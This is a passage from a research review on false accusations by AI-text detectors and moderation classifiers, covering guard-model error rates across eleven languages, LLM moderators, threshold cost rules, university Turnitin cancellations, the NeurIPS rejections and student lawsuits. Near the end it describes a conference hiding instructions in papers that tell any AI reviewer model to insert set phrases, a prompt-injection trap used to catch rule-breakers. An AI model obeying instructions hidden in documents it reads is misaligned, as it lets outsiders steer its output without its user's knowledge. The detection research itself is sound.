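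If a detector's scores stay the same, lowering its threshold can never reduce the number of false flags. A detector that judges only by typicality also can't avoid Smirnov's minimum as long as formal human writing and machine text overlap in typicality.

A broader limit applies to detectors that use every feature of a text. The difference between their detection rate and their false-positive rate for a group can't exceed the real difference between that group's texts and machine texts. If an AI model wrote exactly like scientists, a detector that caught 90% of its output would also flag 90% of scientists' texts.

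In the tests described here, Pangram caught about 75% of AI science passages written in an author's style and flagged none of the 165 human ones. Current models' writing therefore still differed enough from human writing, at least in that sample, for a detector to catch most of it without flagging scientists. Better imitation could reduce the difference, and might do so more quickly in highly standardised genres.

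A missing denominator, bad formatting data and too few examples of harmless formal prose cause false flags only in particular detector designs. In watermark detection, false flags do not depend on how a person writes, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), because the test looks for a hidden signal that human text should match only by chance. But the test works only if the AI model's developer has added the signal.

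It remains unknown whether a detector can catch text from truly new AI models while sparing formal writers whose kind of prose was absent from its training data. Smirnov's failed fixes are good evidence that this is difficult with the detectors tested, but they do not prove it impossible. The commercial results make it less plausible that robust detection always requires flagging many more innocent writers.

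No one has tested whether more robust manipulation detectors flag more innocent writers. A detector may be able to recognise a false promise from facts or from the conversation, neither of which depends on how typical the writing is. But a detector that recognises new tactics by their emotional intensity could wrongly flag sermons, just as AI-text detectors can wrongly flag formal essays.

### An experiment that would decide

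Researchers should freeze each AI-text detector and then test it on text from AI models released afterwards. The human texts should include formal essays, contracts, scientific prose and learners' essays from sources that were not used to develop the detector. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers and found that researchers usually take human texts from whatever collection is convenient. For this test, researchers should instead give people and AI models the same writing tasks and format all the texts the same way.

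The researchers would train several copies of each open detector that differ only in their human examples:

- informal texts only;
- informal texts and one kind of formal text;
- informal texts and several kinds of formal text, always excluding the kind in the test.

The copies should have training sets of the same size, so that extra data alone can't explain an improvement. The researchers would compare them at the threshold that catches 90% of the new models' output. They would also test each copy at a threshold set in advance using separate human texts, because an institution can't set its threshold using AI models that don't exist yet.

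If the detector trained on several kinds of formal text flagged few innocent writers of a kind it had not seen, the training data would explain the false flags. If false flags fell only for the kinds it had trained on, developers would have to collect examples from every group they wanted to protect. If they stayed high even for those kinds, the likely cause would be the detector's design or real overlap between the texts.

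A single detector could disprove the general claim that robustness requires many false flags by catching 90% of text from new models while flagging fewer than 1% of writers in every unseen group. If it flagged none of about 300 human texts by different authors in one group, that would show with 95% confidence that its false-flag rate for that group is below 1%. A detector's failure wouldn't prove the claim, because a better detector might still succeed.

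A test of manipulation detectors would leave one tactic, such as false scarcity, out of training. Researchers would then check whether each detector recognised that tactic in both calm and emphatic messages, and count how often it wrongly flagged honest appeals with the same range of tone. If the detectors that caught more of the new tactic also flagged more honest emphatic appeals, but no more calm ones, that would be the first direct evidence that Smirnov's trade-off extends to manipulation.

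## Whether systems that read meaning flag fewer innocent people

A detector that classified messages by their function could, in principle, recognise a new form of manipulation without flagging people for their dialect or emphasis. No study cited here has tested such a detector on grooming, scams or coercion. The nearest substitutes are guard models and general-purpose language models, which can process a whole sentence. Some of them flag far fewer harmless messages that resemble harmful ones than older classifiers do, but their results still depend partly on wording. Nearly all the tests concern hate speech or toxicity.

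### One cause for two kinds of error

Researchers usually treat false flags as a problem of fairness and missed harm as a problem of coverage. Sabadin and colleagues trace both to software that judges by wording, but they call this shared cause an inference because the evidence for the two errors comes mostly from different groups of speakers. Studies of dialect bias mainly concern varieties of English, while studies of missed harm mainly concern languages with little training data.

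As mentioned earlier, they expect a system that recognises function to match individual native speakers and to perform more evenly across languages. To compare software with people, they calculate the annotators' balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of harmful texts flagged + share of harmless texts not flagged) / 2.

For yes-or-no judgements, this equals the AUC, which allows a direct comparison with a detector's AUC. The comparison favours software, because a detector can have a high AUC even if its developers chose a poor threshold.

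### Five systems in eleven languages

The test used HateCheck's short English texts and similar sets in ten other languages. Each language's set had 882–973 harmless texts that resemble hate speech, such as sentences that mention a group, reject hate or quote it to criticise it. Each set also had 138–145 examples of implicit hate, which contain no slurs, swearing or open insults.

Sabadin and colleagues tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The guard models were two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and PolyGuard, with 7 billion. The table gives the share of look-alikes each system flagged, followed by the share of implicit hate it missed.

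| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0.0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

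In English, PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate but flagged well over half of the look-alikes, more than the keyword list did. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged less than half as many look-alikes but missed more hate. Much of this difference probably comes from their thresholds, since their AUCs were similar (0.87 for PolyGuard and 0.84 for Qwen3Guard 8B).

The keyword list flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi words are in a different script. All three guard models flagged fewer look-alikes in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate. Both errors matter because, judged by false positives alone, these systems would appear to treat Hindi speakers best.

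The next table compares how well each system ranked implicit hate above the look-alikes. The figures are AUCs, except for those of the keyword list, which gives no score, and the native speakers, which are balanced accuracies.

| System | Average of the other nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
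| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, including English, but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Lack of exposure to those two languages can't fully explain this, because PolyGuard's developers trained it on both. The gap between the best and worst language was also wider for the larger models, at 0.29 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 0.33 for PolyGuard, compared with 0.20 for the small model.

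Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the standard was unusually low because French annotators had called 55% of the look-alikes hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still classify posts largely by wording, but the guard models' low scores could have other causes. Developers built these models to judge requests to an AI model under broad safety rules, not to identify hate speech. A guard model might detect that a post quotes a slur to criticise it and still class the post as unsafe under its own rules. In Arabic, it might simply process the language poorly.

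The texts also limit what the test can show, because they are artificial and the look-alikes resemble implicit hate in general without matching it sentence by sentence. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have seen it in training, which would inflate their scores. None of the five systems was designed to recognise function, so the test could reveal failures in existing software but not show that the proposed alternative works. Sabadin and colleagues' ties to a company that builds such systems make an independent test of the alternative more important.

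### Why one group always looks badly served

A comparison of many groups will nearly always find one that seems to fare much worse than another, even if a system treats them all alike. Suppose a detector has a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups, and researchers test it on 100 texts per group. Chance alone makes each measured rate vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

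Among ten such measurements, the highest and lowest are typically about three standard deviations apart. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the average gap between the highest and lowest was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.6 points with 400 texts per group and rose to 11.1 with twenty groups of 100 texts.

Resampling the data many times, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, does not solve this problem. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, so when the true gap was zero, the intervals never included it. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 64–76% of the time.

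Sabadin and colleagues instead shuffle the results among the languages many times and measure the gap after each shuffle. The average is the gap to expect if language made no difference. They keep all the sentences from one template together in each shuffle, because a system that misclassifies one often misclassifies the rest. The table gives the observed gaps in percentage points, with the expected gaps in brackets.

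| System | Gap in look-alikes flagged | Gap in implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 (8.5) | 45.7 (19.7) |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 (10.1) | 35.7 (23.3) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 (11.6) | 68.6 (23.5) |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 (12.6) | 39.3 (12.7) |

The two larger guard models missed much more hate in some languages than in others, but their false-positive rates varied across languages by no more than chance would predict. This weakens one of the paper's claims. Sabadin and colleagues say PolyGuard fails in both ways in Arabic, where it flagged more look-alikes than in any other language and missed more hate than in any except Hindi. The high rate of missed hate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the high false-positive rate could be.

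In languages where the older systems flagged more look-alikes, they tended to miss less hate. The more of a language's offensive words the keyword list contained, the more look-alikes it flagged and the less hate it missed (a correlation of −0.91 between the two error rates). The classifier showed a similar pattern (−0.73) because its scores ran higher in some languages than in others while its threshold stayed the same. These results support the idea that both errors can have one cause, but they don't support the idea that both usually fall on the same people.

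### Language models asked directly about hate

General-purpose language models do better when asked whether a text is hate speech. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, put that question to four current models, including DeepSeek Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, for each HateCheck text. The models' balanced accuracy was 0.953–0.966 on the full English set. Sabadin and colleagues used a harder selection of texts, so this result does not show that the models match native speakers.

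The models also handled quotation much better than older systems. MiniMax wrongly flagged 16% of texts that quoted hate to criticise it (27 of 173), while Perspective flagged 84% in the original HateCheck study. Reclaimed slurs remained a problem. Another model, GLM, flagged 13 harmless texts about Black people, and 8 of them used reclaimed slurs.

Some remaining errors are disagreements about definitions. All four models misjudged the same 26 texts. In 24 of these, they flagged personal abuse, such as "You are human garbage," or attacks on targets outside HateCheck's protected groups.

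Other errors show that the models applied the same rule unevenly. One model, Hy4, classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hateful. Giving it HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably reduce the difference. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants when given it.

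A system that is highly accurate on test sentences may still be wrong about most of what it flags on a real platform. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many more harmless ones.

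Both results can be true because hateful tweets are rare. If a model correctly classified 96% of hateful tweets and 96% of harmless ones, only one flag in fifteen would be right. Ordinary tweets may be easier to classify than HateCheck's look-alikes, but even if the model wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless tweets, more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

### Does more context help?

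A model that reads meaning should make fewer mistakes when it can see what a comment is replying to. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested this on 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had labelled. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 on all the comments and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a sample.

Without any context, Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments that did not contain "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic but accepted the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". In a sample of clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion, changing these pronouns reduced its false-flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. The pronouns caused some of the flags, although replies that address someone directly may also differ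 in other ways.

Haiku tended to flag replies more often the deeper they were in a discussion, although the human labels showed no such rise. Giving Haiku the previous comment increased this error from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. By contrast, human raters who saw the previous comment called 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, while the original raters, who had not seen it, called 7.2% toxic.

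Yue and Vance tested only comments and conversations, but the same error could affect sermons and charity appeals, which also address their audience as "you". A moderator might also want much more context than a previous comment provides, such as the relationship between two people.

### Does a written policy help?

A platform can give a language model its rules in plain words, including exceptions for harmless uses. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tried this with posts from the social network Bluesky. Some prompts contained only short definitions of prohibited content. Others added the platform's reasons, detailed rules or both. The detailed rules, which included an exception for crude language that does not attack anyone, roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged.

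The researchers also compared guard models with general-purpose ones. The safe posts in the table come from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The other two columns cover a random sample of 1,000 posts.

| Model and rules | Safe posts flagged | Unsafe posts caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, its own rules | 15.3% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama Guard, Bluesky's policy | 4.5% | 50% | 16% |
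| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 2.0% | 83% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6, Bluesky's policy | 0% | 58% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5, Bluesky's policy | 0% | 67% | 55% |

Llama Guard did better when given Bluesky's policy, but still worse than Llama 4, the general-purpose model it was built from. Training a model on one fixed set of safety rules may make it harder for the model to apply another. Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 flagged no safe posts, the most encouraging result here for harmless writers, but those posts came from organisations, which rarely write in dialect or trade affectionate insults. In the random sample, where anyone could be the author, nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong. That sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so its figures are rough.

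Models have more trouble when they must judge one aspect of a message and ignore the others. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave models three separate rules: flag strongly offensive wording, flag harmful intent, or flag usable instructions for causing harm. Under the wording rule, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the rule exempted. Under the intent rule, GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the violations in a collection of news comments and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 25%, although both found at least 80% of the violations in another collection.

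The models also confused one rule with another. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" suggests harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 flagged it under both the intent rule and the instruction rule. In chatbot conversations where the two rules required different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right 17% of the time and Gemini 7%. The correct answers came from a formula applied to another language model's ratings. In a check of 200 texts, those answers matched the majority of human annotators 82–98% of the time, depending on the rule.

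In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how four moderation systems and four general-purpose models handled reclaimed slurs, using 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. Neither type was consistently better. WildGuard, a guard model designed for conversations with AI, flagged every reclaimed use. Written definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use made GPT-4o and Gemma 2 more accurate but made Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate.

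Telling a guard model called ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed lowered its average score for reclaimed slurs by 0.13, but also lowered its score for derogatory ones by 0.06. Fewer harmless posts crossed the threshold, but the model became more likely to miss real abuse. Most of the models in this study date from 2024, so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

### Privacy and the definition of harm

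Software might need the child's age, the sender's identity and their earlier messages to distinguish a groomer's request for secrecy from a sibling's. A platform can't know in advance which conversations are harmful, so it would have to collect this information about everyone. If one conversation in 1,000 involved grooming, the software would analyse 999 harmless conversations for each harmful one. This intrusion would occur even if the software never flagged an innocent person.

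A platform could intrude less by examining a conversation only after a message contained suspicious words. But groomers often begin with praise and small talk, so the software would miss many of the cases where context matters most. Sabadin and colleagues did not measure how much context a system needs.

Someone must also decide what counts as harm, and members of the same community often disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about slurs that their communities have reclaimed. Agreement was low for all three slurs, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The 21 annotators came from networks of AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities, but their disagreement shows that hiring annotators from a community does not guarantee a single correct answer.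 Chance and Chang used majority votes from the same annotations, so this disagreement may also explain some of the errors they found.

Developers of guard models disagree about definitions too. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Llama Guard agreed only weakly with two other guard models (kappas of 0.30 and 0.34). Its categories come from Meta's usage policy and give much weight to privacy and intellectual property, whereas the other two use categories from academic research. One guard model could therefore flag someone who is harmless under another's rules, even if both interpreted the message correctly.

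### The missing data

To test whether a system recognises a message's function, researchers need to show it the same message in different situations. For example, they could present "don't tell your mum about our chats" after a conversation about a surprise party, then after one in which an unknown adult tries to isolate a child. The system should flag only the second case. Researchers should also word each harmful request in several ways, including politely and in dialect, and check that the verdict stays the same.

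Testing a detector on pairs of texts that merely share a slur is not enough to show that it reads meaning. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) describes Hindi-English texts that either use a slur as abuse or criticise its use. A simple word-based classifier judged both texts in a pair correctly up to 82% of the time, because the critical texts contained phrases such as "mat bolo" ("don't say"), which it could recognise without understanding the criticism. Using an identical message in both versions removes such clues from the message, though researchers would still need to vary the wording of the surrounding conversations.

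*IMPACTeen* (2026), a new dataset, provides part of the data needed to test whether systems that read meaning flag fewer innocent people. It covers manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' communication and varies the speakers' relationship, including parent and child, teacher and student, and romantic partners. Researchers could build on it by placing identical messages in several of these relationships. Native speakers should write the texts in each language, and people outside the companies that sell detectors should run the test.

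The researchers would train two versions of the same model on the same conversations. One would see only individual messages, while the other would also see the earlier conversation and the speakers' relationship. They would then compare false flags, with thresholds set so that both versions catch the same share of harmful messages. With about 200 harmless texts per group, they could usually detect that one group had a false-positive rate of 20% when everyone else's was 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% would take about 800 texts per group. They would need larger samples if the texts came from shared templates.

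If the version with context flagged fewer harmless messages in every group, that would be good evidence that reading meaning protects innocent people. If it improved only in English, the other languages would probably need more training data. If it did no better in any group, people would have lost more privacy for no benefit.

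## How many false accusations are acceptable

Any detector that catches some of its targets will probably also flag innocent people if it screens enough text, so an institution that uses one has to decide how many false flags to accept. That depends heavily on what happens after a flag. The audit, policies and lawsuits in this section involve screening for AI-written text, not for manipulation.

### Comparing detectors under a cap

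Jabarian and Imas compared detectors under several policy caps, the limits on false positives described earlier. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. Four AI models each wrote 1,992 matching passages.

The table shows how much AI text each detector missed under three caps. The ranges cover the four AI models.

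| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap | Missed at a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open) | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap and still caught nearly all the text from every model. GPTZero flagged about 14 human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because it gave them its highest scores. The 0.5% cap allows only nine false flags, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing, which made its miss rate 100%. Under a 1% cap, which allows 19 false flags, it missed very little.

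The open detector, trained on output from the old model GPT-2, was useless under any cap on false accusations. Even at the thresholds that best balanced false accusations against misses, the share of human writing it flagged ranged from 31% for Amazon reviews to 78% for news articles.

Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test, so a school that copied a threshold could exceed its cap on false accusations. Pangram also did worse on very short reviews. In a separate test of about 160 passages under 50 words, it flagged 1.9% of the human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the human-written restaurant reviews.

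The audit included no student essays, although Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap for education. It also had no contracts, sermons or campaign speeches, and no information about the writers' first language or dialect. The results therefore can't show whether Pangram would stay under 0.5% for the writers other studies found most at risk.

### The price of an extra catch

A cap limits false flags regardless of what the institution gains from them. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the manipulation detector caught 90 of 100 manipulative messages and flagged 10% of the 900 harmless messages from a group with a suspect writing style. Suppose its developers then update it to catch new tactics, and it now catches 95 of the 100 but flags 20% of the group's harmless messages.

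| | Original detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages caught | 90 | 95 |
| False flags on the exposed group | 90 | 180 |
| False flags on everyone else | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 33% | 26% |

The change adds 5 catches and 90 false flags, or 18 false flags for each added catch, and all 90 fall on one group. These numbers are invented, but Smirnov's trade-off would produce the same pattern in AI-text detectors.

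An institution should adopt such a change only if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it adds:

π × ΔD × M > Σ (q₉ × ΔF₉ × C₉), summed over all groups *g*.

On the left, π is the share of messages that are manipulative, ΔD is the gain in the detection rate and M is the cost of missing one manipulative message. On the right, the small 9 stands for the group *g*: q₉ is the share of all messages that are harmless and come from that group, ΔF₉ is the rise in its false-positive rate and C₉ is the cost of one false flag to a member. In the example, the rule becomes

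0.01 × 0.05 × M > 0.09 × 0.10 × C, or M > 18 × C.

The hardened detector is worth adopting only if missing a manipulative message is more than 18 times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

That ratio depends on how common manipulation is. If one message in ten were manipulative instead of one in a hundred, the same change would add 50 catches and 82 false flags, or fewer than two false flags per catch. A platform facing a scam campaign could therefore reasonably accept a detector it should reject at other times.

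The harms are harder to estimate, and they can differ between groups. A suspended student might lose a term, while one who is studying abroad might lose the right to stay in the country. The rule also treats 90 false flags on one group as no worse than 90 spread across everyone. People who consider this concentration unfair in itself could add a second condition, such as a maximum false-positive rate of 5% for every group, which both detectors in the example would fail.

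### Ranking, review and punishment

The same detector can be worth using for one purpose and not for another. The next table applies the rule to the hardened detector, using invented harm values of 100 units for a manipulative message that gets through and 50 for a wrongful penalty.

| What a flag does | Assumptions | Harm prevented | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly lowers the message's ranking | This halves the harm of a manipulative message and costs a harmless writer 1 unit | 250 | 90 |
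| Sends the message to a human reviewer | Each review costs 2 units, and reviewers wrongly penalise one harmless writer in ten | 500 | 630 |
| Penalises the writer automatically | Every false flag leads to a penalty | 500 | 4,500 |

An automatic penalty is by far the worst use. Human review narrowly fails here, but if reviewers wrongly penalised only one harmless writer in 50, the added harm would fall from 630 to 270 and the change would be worthwhile.

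Wrongly lowering one message's ranking does little damage, but the writer never learns about it and can't object, so nobody corrects the error. A preacher whose sermons all drop in the rankings could lose most of an audience without knowing why, and the harm would then be much greater than one unit per message.

### Screening the same people repeatedly

False-positive rates usually describe a single text, but students and regular users of a platform submit many. If a detector's errors are unrelated to one another, the chance that it flags an honest writer at least once in *n* texts is

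1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

where f is the false-positive rate. With a rate of 1% and 40 essays over a degree, the chance is 33%. A cap of 0.5% reduces it to 18%. In the manipulation example, a member of the exposed group who sends ten harmless messages has a 65% chance of at least one flag from the original detector and an 89% chance from the hardened one.

In practice, a student who is falsely flagged once is probably more likely to be flagged again, because people keep much of their style from one text to the next. In the extreme case, a 1% false-positive rate means the detector flags every essay by one honest student in a hundred and none by the others. Far fewer honest students are then accused, but each of them has 40 flags and looks like a habitual cheat. A school that treated a second flag as confirmation of the first would be counting the same evidence twice.

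### What universities decided

Several universities have used a vendor's error rate to estimate how many of their own papers a detector would wrongly flag. Vanderbilt University submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, according to its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector* (2023). At the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged around 750 of them. The university also objected that Turnitin would not explain how its detector worked.

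Washington State University made a similar calculation when it cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Its vice provost reported in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) that the university had screened 148,547 pieces of work in one term. At a 1% false positive rate, that would mean about 1,485 false flags. Both universities' figures are estimates that apply the vendor's rate to every text, although only human-written texts can produce false flags, and the true rate for those students might be higher or lower than 1%.

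Davis also reported that 33% of the university's hearings about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. The hearing boards ruled only that the evidence was insufficient, so this doesn't mean that a third of the accused students were innocent. But the university's rules should have prevented those students' hearings.

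In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on a faculty forum, some of the university's teachers complained that the cancellation came without warning in the middle of a term, and that they were already struggling with substantial unauthorised AI use, especially in online and writing-heavy courses. The two universities' calculations leave out the harm these teachers were concerned about, which comes from AI use that goes undetected.

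Other universities kept the detector but limited how staff can use its scores. The University of Southern Mississippi tells staff that they can't use a score as the only evidence and that the detector is unreliable on texts under 300 words. The University of Kansas describes the output as "information, not an indictment" in *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*.

Mount Royal University argues in its *Advisory* that a score can't establish misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that guilt is more likely than innocence. One of its reasons is that Turnitin warns against relying on the score alone. But if a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and flags 1% of human ones, a flag is more likely right than wrong whenever more than about 1.2% of essays are AI-written. For a student from a group with a 20% false-positive rate, that share would have to exceed 20%. A score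 could therefore meet the standard for an average student but not for one whose writing style is often wrongly flagged, and the university seldom knows which kind of student it has accused.

Some universities leave Turnitin for reasons other than false flags, so the number of cancellations is a poor measure of how many consider the error rate too high. The University of Waterloo cited unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). Southampton left over the alleged use of students' work to train AI, which Turnitin denies (Times Higher Education, *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*, 2026). Arcadia University blamed new contract terms in *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026)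 reports that Newcastle and Westminster have also decided not to renew their contracts.

### The NeurIPS rejections

In June 2026, NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, announced that it would reject 178 papers based on a detector's results (NeurIPS, 2026). These made up 18.4% of the submissions to its position paper track, and their authors could not normally appeal. For another 123 papers, it asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rules, which allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes.

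The track's chairs screened the papers with Pangram, which divides a text into sections and scores it by the share of sections it flags as AI-written. With the default sections of 250–350 words, a short AI-written passage could get a much longer section flagged, so the chairs switched to sections of about 100 words. The share of papers that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

The chairs also checked for false flags by running Pangram on 159 papers that another conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT. None scored even 50% at the default setting. In another test, on ten passages, Pangram never flagged human writing that an AI model had edited in permitted ways. Finding no errors in 159 papers is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.9%, or at most 18 wrongly flagged papers among the track's 969. Most of the 178 rejected papers therefore probably contained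 a lot of AI writing. The chairs did not report results by authors' first language, so any errors could still be concentrated among non-native speakers.

The weaker part of the decision is how the chairs treated lower scores:

| Pangram score | Other grounds for rejection | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | 79 |
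| At least 50% | The authors said they had not used AI, or did not declare any use | 22 |

An author who truthfully reported using no AI faced rejection at a score of 50%, whereas one who admitted to some AI use did not face automatic rejection on the score alone until 90%. Authors who lied about using AI arguably deserve less leniency, but the lower threshold also applied to honest ones. The second rule has the problem described above, since two flagged papers by the same person may reflect a single habit of style.

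The chairs argued that the research community should not bear the burden of distinguishing responsible from irresponsible AI use in borderline cases. Under the cost rule, they gave great weight to reviewers' time and less to the harm to a wrongly rejected author, who could submit the paper elsewhere. A university deciding whether to expel a student can't assume that the student has a similar alternative.

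Another AI conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, caught rule-breakers without judging their style. It banned reviewers from using AI and hid instructions in the papers it sent them, telling any AI model to include certain phrases in its review. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, the conference caught about 2% of authors this way and rejected their papers. A reviewer who writes formulaic prose would be unlikely to use the planted phrases by chance. The method works only when the institution supplies the text that people feed to the AI model, and only until they learn to look for hidden instructions.

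### Lawsuits and civil-rights law

Students have begun to challenge accusations in court. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, received a score of 100% from Turnitin on a history essay. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newsday reported that the university considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, and that Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them.

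In January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding against Newby and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The professor who made the accusation had later sent Newby an email that undermined it. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, ignored results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written, and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. According to Newsday, Adelphi defended itself by calling Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and saying the professor had also used his own judgement.

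Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was accurate. Courts in New York ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so a student there has a better chance of winning by challenging an unfair procedure than an unreliable score. Suing can also make an accusation public. A University of Michigan student challenging discipline for unauthorised AI use can't sue under a pseudonym, as Reason reported in *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

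The U.S. Department of Education once addressed false flags in its guidance *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024), which described a hypothetical class in which a detector wrongly flags the only two English learners and the teacher fails them both. The department said a complaint on these facts would probably justify an investigation under Title VI, the law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes.

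The department has marked that guidance "formally rescinded" and keeps it online only as a historical record. Title VI has not changed, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund stresses in *Policy Watch* that laws remain in force when an agency withdraws its guidance on them. A wrongly accused English learner can still complain, but can no longer cite an official example that matches the case.

### Appeals, separate thresholds and drafts

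Appeals let an institution correct false flags without giving up detection, but they help only the students who appeal. If half of the wrongly accused students appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 60% of the wrongful accusations still stand. Students with little confidence in their English might be less likely to contest a finding. If so, appeals would help least where false flags are most common. The Adelphi case shows that an appeal offers little protection when the official who made the original decision hears it.

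Group-specific thresholds would prevent some of the errors. In the manipulation example, if the platform raised the threshold for the exposed group until the group's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 5%, there would be 135 fewer false flags. If the group wrote nine of the 100 manipulative messages, and the detection rate for those fell from 95% to 60%, the detector would miss about three more. The change would be worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a false flag.

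The extra misses could hurt the same group, though, because people often write to others in their own community. Manipulators could also imitate the group's style or claim to belong to it. The platform would also need to record each person's group, which many people would reasonably refuse to disclose.

Separate thresholds may be legally risky for schools as well. The rescinded guidance describes a test that the department often used. The first step is to determine whether a school treated similar students differently because of race, colour or national origin. If it did, the school needs a legitimate reason that is not a pretext. A school would probably need such a reason to set a separate threshold for students from certain countries, but probably not for a type of assignment, such as lab reports. No study cited here has tested thresholds for different groups of people in practice.

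Drafts offer more direct evidence, because they show how a text developed instead of what it sounds like. NeurIPS asked the 123 authors for an online version history showing the paper before and after they used AI, and an analysis of what the AI had changed, though it said it would consider equivalent evidence. But its published policy had only asked authors to declare their AI use, so someone who wrote offline and kept no earlier versions might have had nothing to show.

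A school could avoid that unfairness by announcing the requirement before students start writing. The requirement would still put the burden of proof on accused students and make them show unfinished work. Drafts also don't prove authorship, since a student can copy out an AI-written essay gradually or ask an AI model for rough versions.

### Experienced human readers

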